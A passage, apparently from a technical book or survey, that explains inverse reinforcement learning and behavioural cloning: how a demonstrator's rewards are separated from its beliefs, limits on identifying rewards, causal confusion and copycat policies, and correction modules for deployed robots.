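Early methods looked for the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the maximum-entropy approach that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 has mostly replaced them. It allows for a demonstrator who sometimes chooses badly. In the form that also copes with actions whose results are random, it comes down to three equations:

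Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of doing a now and choosing later actions in the same way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is a softened maximum, close to the value of the best action when that action is much better than the rest. The last equation is the softmax rule from the nursery example, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. Q and V depend on each other, so the program starts from a guess and applies the first two equations repeatedly until the values converge.

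To keep the search manageable, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as whether a place is the destination. Training then goes round a loop:

1. Solve for Q and V under the current weights.
2. Compute the policy π that follows from them.
3. Work out how a small change in each weight would alter the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, Σ log π(a | s).
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that raises it, and start again.

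For a single demonstrated action, the third step gives the change in Q for that action minus the average change over all actions, weighted by the current policy. Training therefore raises the value of the demonstrated action relative to what the current policy would have done.

Suppose an open door is worth an unknown amount r to the lift attendant when the lift is there, pressing reduces her reward by 1, and she believes the door opens only if she presses. Her choice is over in one step, so Q is r − 1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing. If she presses 99 times out of 100, the slope of the log-likelihood is 99 − 100π, where π is the probability of a press under the current estimate of r. At r = 0, π is 0.27 and the slope is 72, so the estimate increases until it reaches 5.6, where π is 0.99 and the slope is zero.

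That answer depended on an assumption about what the button does. The dynamics are the causal part of the problem because they determine what would follow from every action, including those the demonstrator never took. Standard methods assume the dynamics are already known, so inverse reinforcement learning in its usual form uses known causes to infer motives and learns no causal structure. Some methods avoid an explicit model of the dynamics, but Herman and colleagues point out that these typically need extra samples from the environment or a simulator.

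### Estimating the dynamics as well

A learner could try to estimate the dynamics by counting what followed each action in the demonstrations, but demonstrators mostly show good actions in good places. For example, a walker who always goes round a forest leaves no record of how hard it is to walk through. The detour is still evidence that the forest is hard to cross, since a walker in a hurry would have cut through if the going were easy.

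Herman and colleagues built a method on this idea. It has three unknowns: the reward R, the real dynamics P, and the dynamics that the demonstrator believes in, P_A. It adjusts all three to maximise

Σ [ log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a) ]

where the sum runs over every recorded step and π depends on R and P_A. This is inverse planning with the causal structure unknown. The first term corresponds to P(A | B, U) in the formula for a demonstrator who may be mistaken, and the second to P(E | A, S). The main difference is that this method looks for the single best-fitting set of values and starts without a prior on any of them.

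For their experiment, Herman and colleagues made a grid from a satellite image of forest and open ground. A step went the intended way 80 per cent of the time on open ground, but only 30 per cent of the time in the forest. The simulated demonstrator preferred roads and, above all, a goal cell, so it had to weigh shortcuts against longer but more reliable routes. The joint method estimated the dynamics more accurately than counting, and its policy was closer to the demonstrator's than those of two rival methods. Its lead in predicting new demonstrations was statistically significant with more than 3 demonstrations, and with more than 12 when the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second map.

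Herman and colleagues obtained these gains with a demonstrator who understood the terrain perfectly. They set P_A equal to P, which is the knowledgeable-agent assumption. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) makes a similar choice. It gives a general formula for inferring an agent's goal together with its changing beliefs about the state of the world, then simplifies the calculation by assuming that those beliefs are always true, since the inference is much harder when beliefs can be false.

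### Inferring a person's mistaken beliefs

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people act sensibly given what they believe, but may be wrong about what their actions do. They cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move.

A program can't learn such beliefs by fitting a model to what happened, because the demonstrator expected something else. Reddy and colleagues instead give the program tasks with known rewards. The program searches for values Q that explain the demonstrator's actions, and at the same time for believed dynamics that would produce those values through the first of the three equations above. Any mismatch in that equation adds a penalty. In principle the method can run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the correct beliefs were then usually too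 difficult to learn.

Even with a known reward, one task isn't enough to infer what someone believes their actions do. If a person keeps trying to reach a single target, every button press is consistent with the belief that all buttons lead straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, so that the same beliefs have to explain moves towards different targets. They also try restricting the believed results of an action to states that some real action could reach.

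Reddy and colleagues first tested this on simulated people. One had mixed up which direction each of four buttons moved it. Another steered a point as if the keys set its velocity, when they set its acceleration, and so kept overshooting the target. From the second person's attempts at 49 tasks, the program correctly inferred that this person believed in a world without inertia. They then tried to infer rewards from a demonstrator who had mixed up the buttons. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed because it treated the mistakes as preferences, but it worked once it used the recovered beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which had to find rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than this. Part of the gap presumably arose because Reddy and colleagues' method was given the rewards when it recovered the beliefs.

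Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program found that their play made most sense in a slower version of the game. To assist them, it used this version to work out where the player seemed to expect the craft to go at each moment, then fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real game. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

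Reddy and colleagues take this as grounds for confidence in the inferred beliefs, which nobody can check directly in a human, but the evidence is rather indirect. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slow craft is easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. Somebody who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much effort.

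### Different rewards and beliefs behind one habit

The attendant example shows why a learner can't uniquely determine rewards and beliefs from behaviour. Let r be the value she places on the door opening, and let Δ be the amount by which she thinks a press raises the probability that it opens. The value of pressing is then r × Δ, plus whatever pressing is worth to her in itself. A learner can infer only this total from her behaviour, so any combination of the three quantities that gives the same total explains her behaviour equally well.

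| Explanation | Worth of an open door | Worth of pressing in itself | Believed effect, Δ | How often she presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is sure that the button works | 5.6 | −1 | 1 | 99% |
| She cares more about the door but thinks the button works half the time | 11.2 | −1 | 0.5 | 99% |
| She knows that the button is dead and enjoys pressing it | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 99% |

Each row pairs a different reward with a different belief about the dynamics, and an observer cannot distinguish the three by watching ordinary shifts, however many. Each row gives a learner a different hint about whether the button works. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. If the analyst knows that the button does not work and assumes that the attendant knows it too, the analyst has to conclude that she likes pressing buttons.

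According to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a program that adjusts reward and dynamics together to fit demonstrations raises the reward for the demonstrated actions and also changes the dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. Without another constraint on the two, the program can't distinguish a high reward from a falsely optimistic belief about what an action does.

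Observing the attendant in new situations can help distinguish the three cases. If she watched an electrician disconnect the button, she would press it only 27 per cent of the time in the first two cases, but would keep pressing it 99 per cent of the time in the third. Now suppose that the door's motor fails and she can open the door only with a crank, which she knows will work but which carries an effort penalty of 8. She would turn it 8 per cent of the time in the first case and 96 per cent in the second. Both tests require the learner to know what the attendant believes about the new situation, and the second also requires knowing how much she minds the effort.

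### Why a fitted reward may fail elsewhere

A learner can't recover a unique reward even if it knows the dynamics and knows that the demonstrator knows them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible under three common assumptions about the demonstrator: that it always acts optimally, that it follows the maximum-entropy model above, or that it follows "Boltzmann rationality", a closely related model that also makes better actions more likely.

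Under the last two, the demonstrator's policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The amount added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the comparison between actions stays the same. The other change shifts reward among the possible results of an action without altering the average for that action. Neither change matters as long as the learner stays in the same environment, because all the remaining rewards rank policies in the same order. If the demonstrator is optimal, the behaviour reveals less, showing which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

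The second kind of change depends on the dynamics and causes problems when they differ. Suppose a coworker at the nursery knows that the blue liquid revives the flowers 85 per cent of the time. A reward of 6 for recovery minus 1 for pouring makes pouring worth 4.1 on average. A flat reward of 4.1 for pouring, whatever happens to the flowers, produces the same behaviour. If the liquid then spoils and works only 10 per cent of the time, a learner with the first reward pours on 40 per cent of occasions, while one with the second still pours on 98 per cent.

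Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the dynamics of the new environment differ at all, even in one state, then under any of the three models the behaviour is compatible with rewards under which different behaviour is best there. Some of these rewards are as far apart as possible on their measure of how different two rewards are. The nursery example shows how a tiny change in the dynamics can matter so much. We can add 150 to the reward whenever a pour succeeds and −850 whenever it fails. If 85 per cent of pours succeed, these additions average exactly zero. At 84 per cent they average −10, and a learner with this reward will almost never pour.

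Nobody would seriously attribute that reward to a coworker, but the theorem concerns what behaviour alone can guarantee. A learner that allows only simple rewards, or only rewards for outcomes, rules out many of the troublesome cases. The reward that Herman and colleagues moved to a second map could depend only on the shade of the ground and on whether a cell was the goal, which may be part of why it worked there. In such cases the result depends partly on the restriction, so there must be good reasons for choosing it.

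### Separating preferences from irrationality

People can fall short of their goals because they hold false beliefs, forget things, plan badly or follow systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann represent all of this with a "planner", a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and model a person as a planner paired with a reward. They ask whether a learner could infer this pair if it already knew the environment and could predict everything the person would do in it.

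A learner can't use the observed policy alone to rule out any reward, because for every reward, some planner turns it into that policy. One such planner produces the policy no matter what the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the learner then does, it may fall short of the best result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

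The usual remedy for this kind of result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and takes the best action at every moment.
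- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and takes the worst action at every moment.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and the implausible explanations add only a few lines of code to that. A sensible explanation also has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that it is longer, but present this as a conjecture. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

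They also point out that behaviour stays the same if the sign of every reward is reversed along with the planner's response to rewards. An attendant who hates open doors but reliably does what she likes least will press the button, ignore it once it is disconnected, and turn the crank exactly as often as one who wants the doors open. In softmax terms, V and β both change sign, so β × V stays the same. The new situations that separated the rows of the table therefore can't distinguish these two attendants.

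### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The replies to these results all add information from outside the recorded behaviour, and they solve different parts of the problem. Observing the demonstrator in several environments helps resolve ambiguity that comes from the dynamics. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing this in 2021 for maximum-entropy demonstrators. Armstrong and Mindermann accept it for optimal demonstrators, but a demonstrator can remain irrational across any number of environments, as the contrary attendant does.

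Another reply is to fix either the reward or the beliefs and learn the other. Standard methods fix the beliefs to learn the reward, whereas Reddy and colleagues fix the reward to learn the beliefs. Fixing the reward is often practical, because an experimenter can tell people to land between the flags, but it still assumes that people try to follow the instruction. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as roughly rational and nobody can derive them from observation alone. People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. For example, hardly anyone in a lift would consider that the attendant might be contrary, although it is mathematically possible.

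Researchers can also build specific human failings into the model. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues on people who give too much weight to the near future, and by Singh and colleagues on people's attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data and reported significant practical difficulties.

No model of a demonstrator will be exactly right, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) frames the problem as finding out how much of the error researchers have to remove. Skalse and Abate have since derived exact conditions under which a demonstrator can depart from each of the three standard models without making the inferred reward wrong. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong model of the demonstrator can produce large errors in the reward, but that improving the model reduces them.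 Freedman and colleagues found, also in experiments, that a mistake about which options the demonstrator had can sometimes be catastrophic. This evidence suggests that a better model of people is worth having even if it is imperfect, but that a learner shouldn't assume small errors in the model will cause only small errors in the reward.

### Observations missing from the record

A demonstrator can look irrational simply because the record is incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the hospital's data leave it out. A standard analysis finds that doctors choose B three times as often as A, and concludes that B is better for everybody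 and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. (With the softmax rule, B comes out ahead by log 3, or 1.1.)

The data are equally consistent with doctors who never make a mistake. Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information would make the doctors look nearly optimal. Their method first finds the single reward that best fits the recorded data and holds it fixed. It then adjusts that reward separately for each patient's record, searching for the smallest adjustments that bring the predicted treatments close enough to the actual ones. Each adjustment applies to a region of the recorded measurements, so the result also suggests where in the data information is missing. The form of the adjustments must be restricted because the program could otherwise make them arbitrarily small and multiply their effect to compensate.

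Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment and records from intensive care. They report that the adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of information they had hidden, and stayed small when the hidden information was unimportant. The method is therefore useful for warning that a data set may lack important information. It can't be used to check whether the doctors were competent, because it assumes that they were, and a careless doctor would look like one with access to a hidden measurement. It also doesn't show whether somebody could safely imitate the doctors without that measurement, because that depends on the causal graph.

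### Robots that infer goals

Inspired by infants, some robotics researchers infer a demonstrator's goal rather than a reward for every state. Lopes and colleagues built a model that weighs a learner's own preferences against emulation and imitation. It compares all possible goals and selects the one that makes the demonstration most probable. They applied it to an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which an adult made a toy mouse hop across a table. Infants were much more likely to copy the hopping if the mouse ended up on bare table than if it ended up in a toy house. The model showed the same difference for nearly all settings of its weights, because without a house the hopping itself is the most likely goal.

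The model also reproduced the original result with the lamp and the forehead. This shows that the original explanation is coherent, although the later experiment with a familiar blanket is evidence against it as an account of how infants behave. Lopes and colleagues gave the model its knowledge of what each action does, and left open how a learner would acquire that knowledge.

Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, had a robot acquire that knowledge by experiment. They built on a study by Meltzoff and Brooks of 12-month-olds, who will turn to follow even a blindfolded adult's gaze. Most infants stopped doing this after wearing an opaque blindfold themselves, but those who had worn one with a window in it continued. The infants seem to have learned from their own experience what a blindfold does and applied this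 to someone else.

The robot, an arm at a table of small objects, first takes random actions and records where the objects end up. Because the actions are random, they count as interventions, and the robot uses the records to estimate P(s′ | s, a). It then watches a person move an object and infers which goal would have made that change likely if the robot had been acting. It chooses its own best action for reaching that goal, so it may push an object that the person grasped. If its chance of success is below a set threshold, it asks the person for help.

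This order avoids much of the ambiguity in the attendant's case because the robot knows the dynamics before inferring goals. But unlike Herman and colleagues' method, it can't learn about causes from the person. It also has to assume that the robot's own experience is a good guide to the person's actions. And because the robot looks only at where objects start and finish, it would probably misread the failed attempts that 18-month-olds understand. If a person's hand slipped, the robot would tend to take the place where the object landed as the goal.

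### Whether a reward can express a human goal

Lange and Kording describe human goals as coarse-grained, made up of parts, dependent on context and changing over time. In their account, people also value understanding for its own sake and care about cooperation, competition and blame. Most of the methods above infer one fixed function that scores states and actions, which seems too limited to represent such goals. For example, the attendant may want the door open for passengers but shut during a fire, and her goals may change if she has a different job next year.

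In principle, a reward function can express many goals that change with circumstances, because the state can include whatever the goal depends on. An open door can have one value when there is a fire and another when there isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the state can even contain the whole history of events, and Benac and colleagues cite methods that let the reward change over time. The stronger objection is that a learner that treats every combination of circumstances as a separate state needs demonstrations of each, whereas one that represents "let passengers out" and "keep smoke out" as separate goals could combine them in a situation it has never seen.

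A richer language for describing goals, however, makes them harder to identify. Three explanations already fit the attendant's one habit when her goals consisted of two numbers, and goals that vary with context and time would fit it in many more ways. Lange and Kording would probably not be much troubled by this, because they argue that in a world as complex as ours, researchers should care less about guarantees of identifiability and more about models that are good enough to act on. How good a model must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner who only wants to imitate the demonstrator doesn't need to know her true preferences, but one who wants to understand her does. A robot that takes over the attendant's shift can use any of the explanations in the table, but an engineer deciding whether to remove the button needs to know which one is true.

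## Choosing which inputs a cloned policy may use

A robot that replaces the lift attendant can clone her policy, but its designers still have to choose its sensors. An extra sensor can make the robot worse at the job even when it helps the robot predict what she would do.

### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive by cloning the same person's driving. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's braking accurately, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. It won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

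This is a case of causal confusion, in which the network uses an effect of braking as if it were the cause. The usual test, checking how well the network predicts actions in held-out demonstrations, doesn't reveal the error because a human is driving in those recordings too, so the light still accompanies braking. The correlation breaks down only when the network drives and the light depends on the network's own braking.

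De Haan and colleagues reproduce a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both networks received overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
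| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the demonstrations better but drove about half as far as the one without. The margins on the collision counts are wide (±5.72 with history), but the network with history did worse on all three measures of driving.

De Haan and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the observations in simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy given this number made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but earned less reward when it played.

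### Searching for the right inputs

Each of n input variables may or may not influence the demonstrator, so there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. Thirty variables already give more than a billion, far too many to train a policy for each. De Haan and colleagues get round this as follows:

1. They train one network on all the subsets together. For each training example, the program draws a random list G of n zeros and ones and blanks out the inputs that have a zero. The network receives the remaining inputs and G itself, and learns to predict the action from whatever it gets.
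2. The program picks a subset and scores the policy that uses it, either by running the policy and recording its total reward or by comparing its actions with the demonstrator's answers to a few questions.
3. It fits a linear model to all the scores so far, with one weight for each variable, to estimate how much including that variable helps.
4. It draws another subset, favouring variables with high weights, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the subset that the weights make most probable.

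To choose its questions, the program runs a mixture of the policies and finds the states where they disagree most. In the driving example, a clear road with the brake light on would be a good state to ask about, because a policy that uses the light would brake there and one that uses the road would not. The linear model replaces a billion separate scores with 30 weights. It could presumably go wrong if two variables help only when the policy can use both.

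Finding the right subset from the demonstrations alone would take less work. A standard method of causal discovery tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each of the three inputs carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the demonstrator's action, but less than 0.03 bits once the past was known. By this test, none of them caused the action, although two did. The test fails because the past almost completely determines the car's present state, so the present state adds almost no information about the action.

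Within tens of episodes of running policies on MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the search found the correct variables and came close to the reward of a policy that had never seen the previous action. Asking the demonstrator also helped, but less. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, is the usual way to use a demonstrator's answers. The learner acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the states it reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. DAgger needed hundreds of answers to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Running policies helped in all three Atari games tested, but asking the demonstrator didn't work there.

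The search also needs inputs that correspond to separate things in the world, which pixels do not. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping each would describe one feature of the scene. To test how much this separation matters, they mixed the MountainCar inputs so that each one combined real causes with the previous action. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search relied on running policies and from −140 to −165 when it relied on queries to the demonstrator.

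### Repeating the last action

De Haan and colleagues chose the previous action as their misleading input, and it may be the most common one in practice. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that it explains many reported cases of causal confusion. A policy that sees the last few frames can often infer the demonstrator's previous action, which helps predict the next one because people mostly keep doing what they were doing.

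Suppose that a driver switches between braking and accelerating 20 times in 1,000 recorded moments. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right 98 per cent of the time. A policy that follows the traffic lights, and reads them correctly 95 per cent of the time, scores lower, although only this policy will ever start moving again after stopping at a red light. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

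Speed can mislead a driving policy in a similar way. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe the "inertia problem" that Codevilla and colleagues reported in 2019, in which a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Designers can hide a brake light from the policy, but the policy needs to know the car's speed to drive well. As a compromise, Bansal and colleagues tried hiding past motion at random during training. De Haan and colleagues found that this kind of random hiding helped less than their search.

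Wen and colleagues detect copying by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. If a clone's actions are easier to predict this way than the demonstrator's, the clone is probably repeating itself. The clone's actions were easier to predict for all six simulated robots they tested. On Hopper, the prediction error for the clone's actions was an eighth of that for the demonstrator's.

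Their remedy uses three networks. The first compresses recent observations into a code, the second predicts the next action from the code, and the third predicts the previous action from it. Training adjusts the code so that the second network succeeds and the third fails. But since the next action usually resembles the previous one, a code without any information about the previous action would be nearly useless. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the third network the correct next action. Training then removes only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already contain.

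The table shows the total reward for two of the robots, which could observe their joint positions but not their velocities.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one observation | 275 | 363 |
| Cloning from two observations | 293 | 592 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 1,086 | 1,296 |
| Search over input subsets, 100 episodes | 145 | 474 |
| DAgger, 100 answers | 978 | 701 |
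| DAgger, 1,000 answers | 1,120 | 2,170 |
| Demonstrator | 1,780 | 2,428 |

A second observation helped because it shows how fast the joints are moving, but most of the benefit appeared only after Wen and colleagues discouraged copying. The subset search did worse than plain cloning, probably because it couldn't separate the inputs into distinct factors. Wen and colleagues' own method didn't significantly improve results when the inputs were images.

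Newer policies can have the opposite fault, with each action depending too little on the one before. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, ran a similar test on diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. Older policies repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did, but in diffusion policies the link between one action and the next was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues made the policy predict its past actions as well as its future ones, nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues' remedy, and the success rate of policies with long histories tripled on average. It therefore makes sense to measure how much a policy copies before trying to stop it. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists copying among the risks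 of giving a policy a long history.

### Hiding inputs without running the policy

Wen and colleagues had to know in advance which variable was misleading, and the subset search has to run policies or question the demonstrator. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither, provided that somebody can choose each demonstration's starting situation.

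In one test, a demonstrator balances a pole on a cart while a square in the corner of the image changes colour according to the last force applied. The experimenters set the cart and pole at random before each demonstration, so the starting positions are unrelated to the square's colour in the first frame, but they affect what the demonstrator does next. For each input, the algorithm looks for a feature of the starting state that is statistically related both to that input and to one of the demonstrator's first few actions. If it finds none, it permanently hides the input from the policy.

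Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm will almost surely never hide an input that the demonstrator uses. The proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the same policy throughout, reacts within a fixed number of steps and uses only inputs that reflect the state of the system. The algorithm may still keep inputs that the demonstrator ignores. It also wouldn't solve the inertia problem, since speed is part of the starting state and drivers respond to it. In the cart test, the resulting policy did about as well as one for which a person had covered the square. In the only other test, with a two-jointed arm, it did somewhat worse than the equivalent policy, probably because the compressed images didn't separate the misleading marker cleanly.

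*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a cruder method that needs only the recordings. The work began with a cloned Pong policy that relied on the score display and played badly when the researchers covered the score. The method hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. This weakens the policy's reliance on the ball as well as on the score. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 100, the method averaged 105.6 across 27 Atari games that displayed the previous action, compared with 73.2 for plain cloning. De Haan and colleagues' network averaged 71.7 when it couldn't search by playing, so the benefit of their method seems to come from the search.

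### Whether the problem is causal

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that this isn't a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues had called the previous state and action a confounder, because they affect both what the learner sees now and what the demonstrator does next. But the learner observes them, so it can correct for them. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain cloning would find the right policy. (Spencer and colleagues accept that a confounder the learner never observes would be different.)

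They blame feedback instead. When a policy brakes by mistake, its next input includes the fact that it has just braked, which makes it brake again, and soon it is in situations that the demonstrations never covered. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs between training and use "covariate shift". In a task of T steps, a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrated situations can make up to T²ε errors. With DAgger the figure can be as low as Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, T²ε is 100 errors, or one at every step, and Tε is a single error.

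If the learner's network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, more demonstrations are enough. If it can't, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach, running the learner in a simulator shows which states it tends to reach, and training can give those states more weight. If the demonstrator never visits some of those states, the learner has to ask the demonstrator for further answers, as DAgger does.

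Whether the argument holds for the brake light depends on the light's timing. If the light comes on slightly after the brake, the recordings contain a few moments when a pedestrian has appeared but the light is still off, and a few when the road is clear but the light is still on. In both cases, the driver responds to the road, so a network trained on enough of these moments could learn to ignore the light. But if the light and the brake always change in the same frame, there are no such moments, and "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" would fit any amount of recorded driving equally well. The learner would then have to know that braking causes the light to come on, or see what the driver does when somebody switches the light on by hand.

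Spencer and colleagues have some experimental support for their view. On seven standard control tasks, plain cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly always performed within the demonstrator's margin of error. With better training and different networks, they also got reasonable results when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning. But they concede that the standard tasks are too easy to show the compounding errors that occur on real robots.

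Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *BPP* that coverage matters. They trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that moved between attempts, so it had to keep track of how many it had pressed. Explicitly training the network to represent this number made it count better on unseen demonstrations. When the robot acted for itself, however, the count was only 18 per cent accurate, compared with 86 per cent for a network without the extra training, and the robot's success rate was 19 per cent, compared with 56 per cent. The network had apparently learned to infer the count from cues that held only in smooth demonstrations. They got better results by replacing the full history with a few key frames, such as the moments when a button went down, which made the histories the robot met in use more like those in training. In tests on real robots,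 success rates were 70 per cent higher than with the best alternative.

A simulated drone is a harder case for the objection. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly the drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames of demonstrations. The policy's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee found the cause by replacing one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the last command changed the next command by 0.85 metres per second, whereas replacing the image or the destination changed it by only 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead.

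DAgger helped only at first, though it should have solved the problem if covariate shift were the only cause. One round produced the first successes, in 21.1 per cent of 180 missions, but further rounds brought no improvement. Withholding both the last command and the velocity mostly stopped the copying, but the drone succeeded in only about 13 per cent of missions. The test isn't clean, because the drone had a narrow field of view and learned from a demonstrator with information it lacked.

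Spencer and colleagues are probably right that most reported cases involve no hidden confounder and that feedback causes much of the poor performance. Knowing which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions is still useful, because a policy that uses only those inputs is more likely to work when the others change.

### Correcting a robot already at work

In November 2026, Guo and colleagues described a new form of the problem, which arises when people correct a robot on site. A robot controlled by a large pretrained model may bring a plug to a socket but miss by a few millimetres. Retraining the model is slow, so Guo and colleagues leave this base model unchanged and add a small correction module. An operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the module learns from these takeovers while the robot keeps working.

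Let a_b be the base model's action and Δ the correction, so that the robot carries out a_b + Δ. If the operator does a_h during a takeover, the natural target for Δ is the difference, a_h − a_b. It also seems natural to show the module the action it is supposed to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that a module which receives a_b ends up with the same task as a clone of the operator. The module's error is

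Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy f = a_b + Δ that predicts the operator's action directly. A module that receives a_b can produce any such policy by outputting f − a_b. Adding the best correction to a_b therefore gives the same policy as the best clone, whatever the training data and the measure of error.

Suppose the base model would move the gripper 10 millimetres to the right, but the operator moves it only 2. The module's target is the difference, −8. A module that receives the 10 as input can subtract it, but it still has to work out the 2 from the camera images, which is the operator's whole task. A small module can't learn that from a handful of takeovers, especially in situations where a much larger model has just failed.

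To solve this, they withhold the base model's action from the module. The module gets the images, the robot's joint positions, the time step and only the size of the base model's intended step. Because the module can no longer copy the action to cancel it, it has to learn a correction to add to the action.

The theorem doesn't prove that a module which sees the action will discard the base model's work. If the base model always went 8 millimetres too far to the right, "subtract 8" would solve both problems, and training might well find it. Guo and colleagues are right that no amount of data removes the shortcut, but with enough takeovers a large enough module could learn the operator's task, and the shortcut would do little harm. The best evidence that it does harm in practice comes from a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. The base model alone succeeded in 57.5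 per cent of trials. Adding the correction module raised this to 95.0 per cent, but when the module also received the base model's action, success fell to 40.0 per cent.

On a real robot, Guo and colleagues tested three kinds of electrical plug, with ten attempts each.

| Method | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| Base model, trained on 5 hours of demonstrations | 10.0% |
| Base model retrained with 2 hours of human corrections (a form of DAgger) | 20.0% |
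| Reinforcement learning with 2 hours of human help | 3.3% |
| Base model with a correction module and 2 hours of takeovers | 53.3% |

The success rate rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent, which is from 3 to 16 successes in 30 attempts. This rise reflects the whole system, which also adjusts the training targets for the operator's slow pace, so the experiment with the pad is better evidence about the effect of withholding the input.

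### Large vision-language-action models

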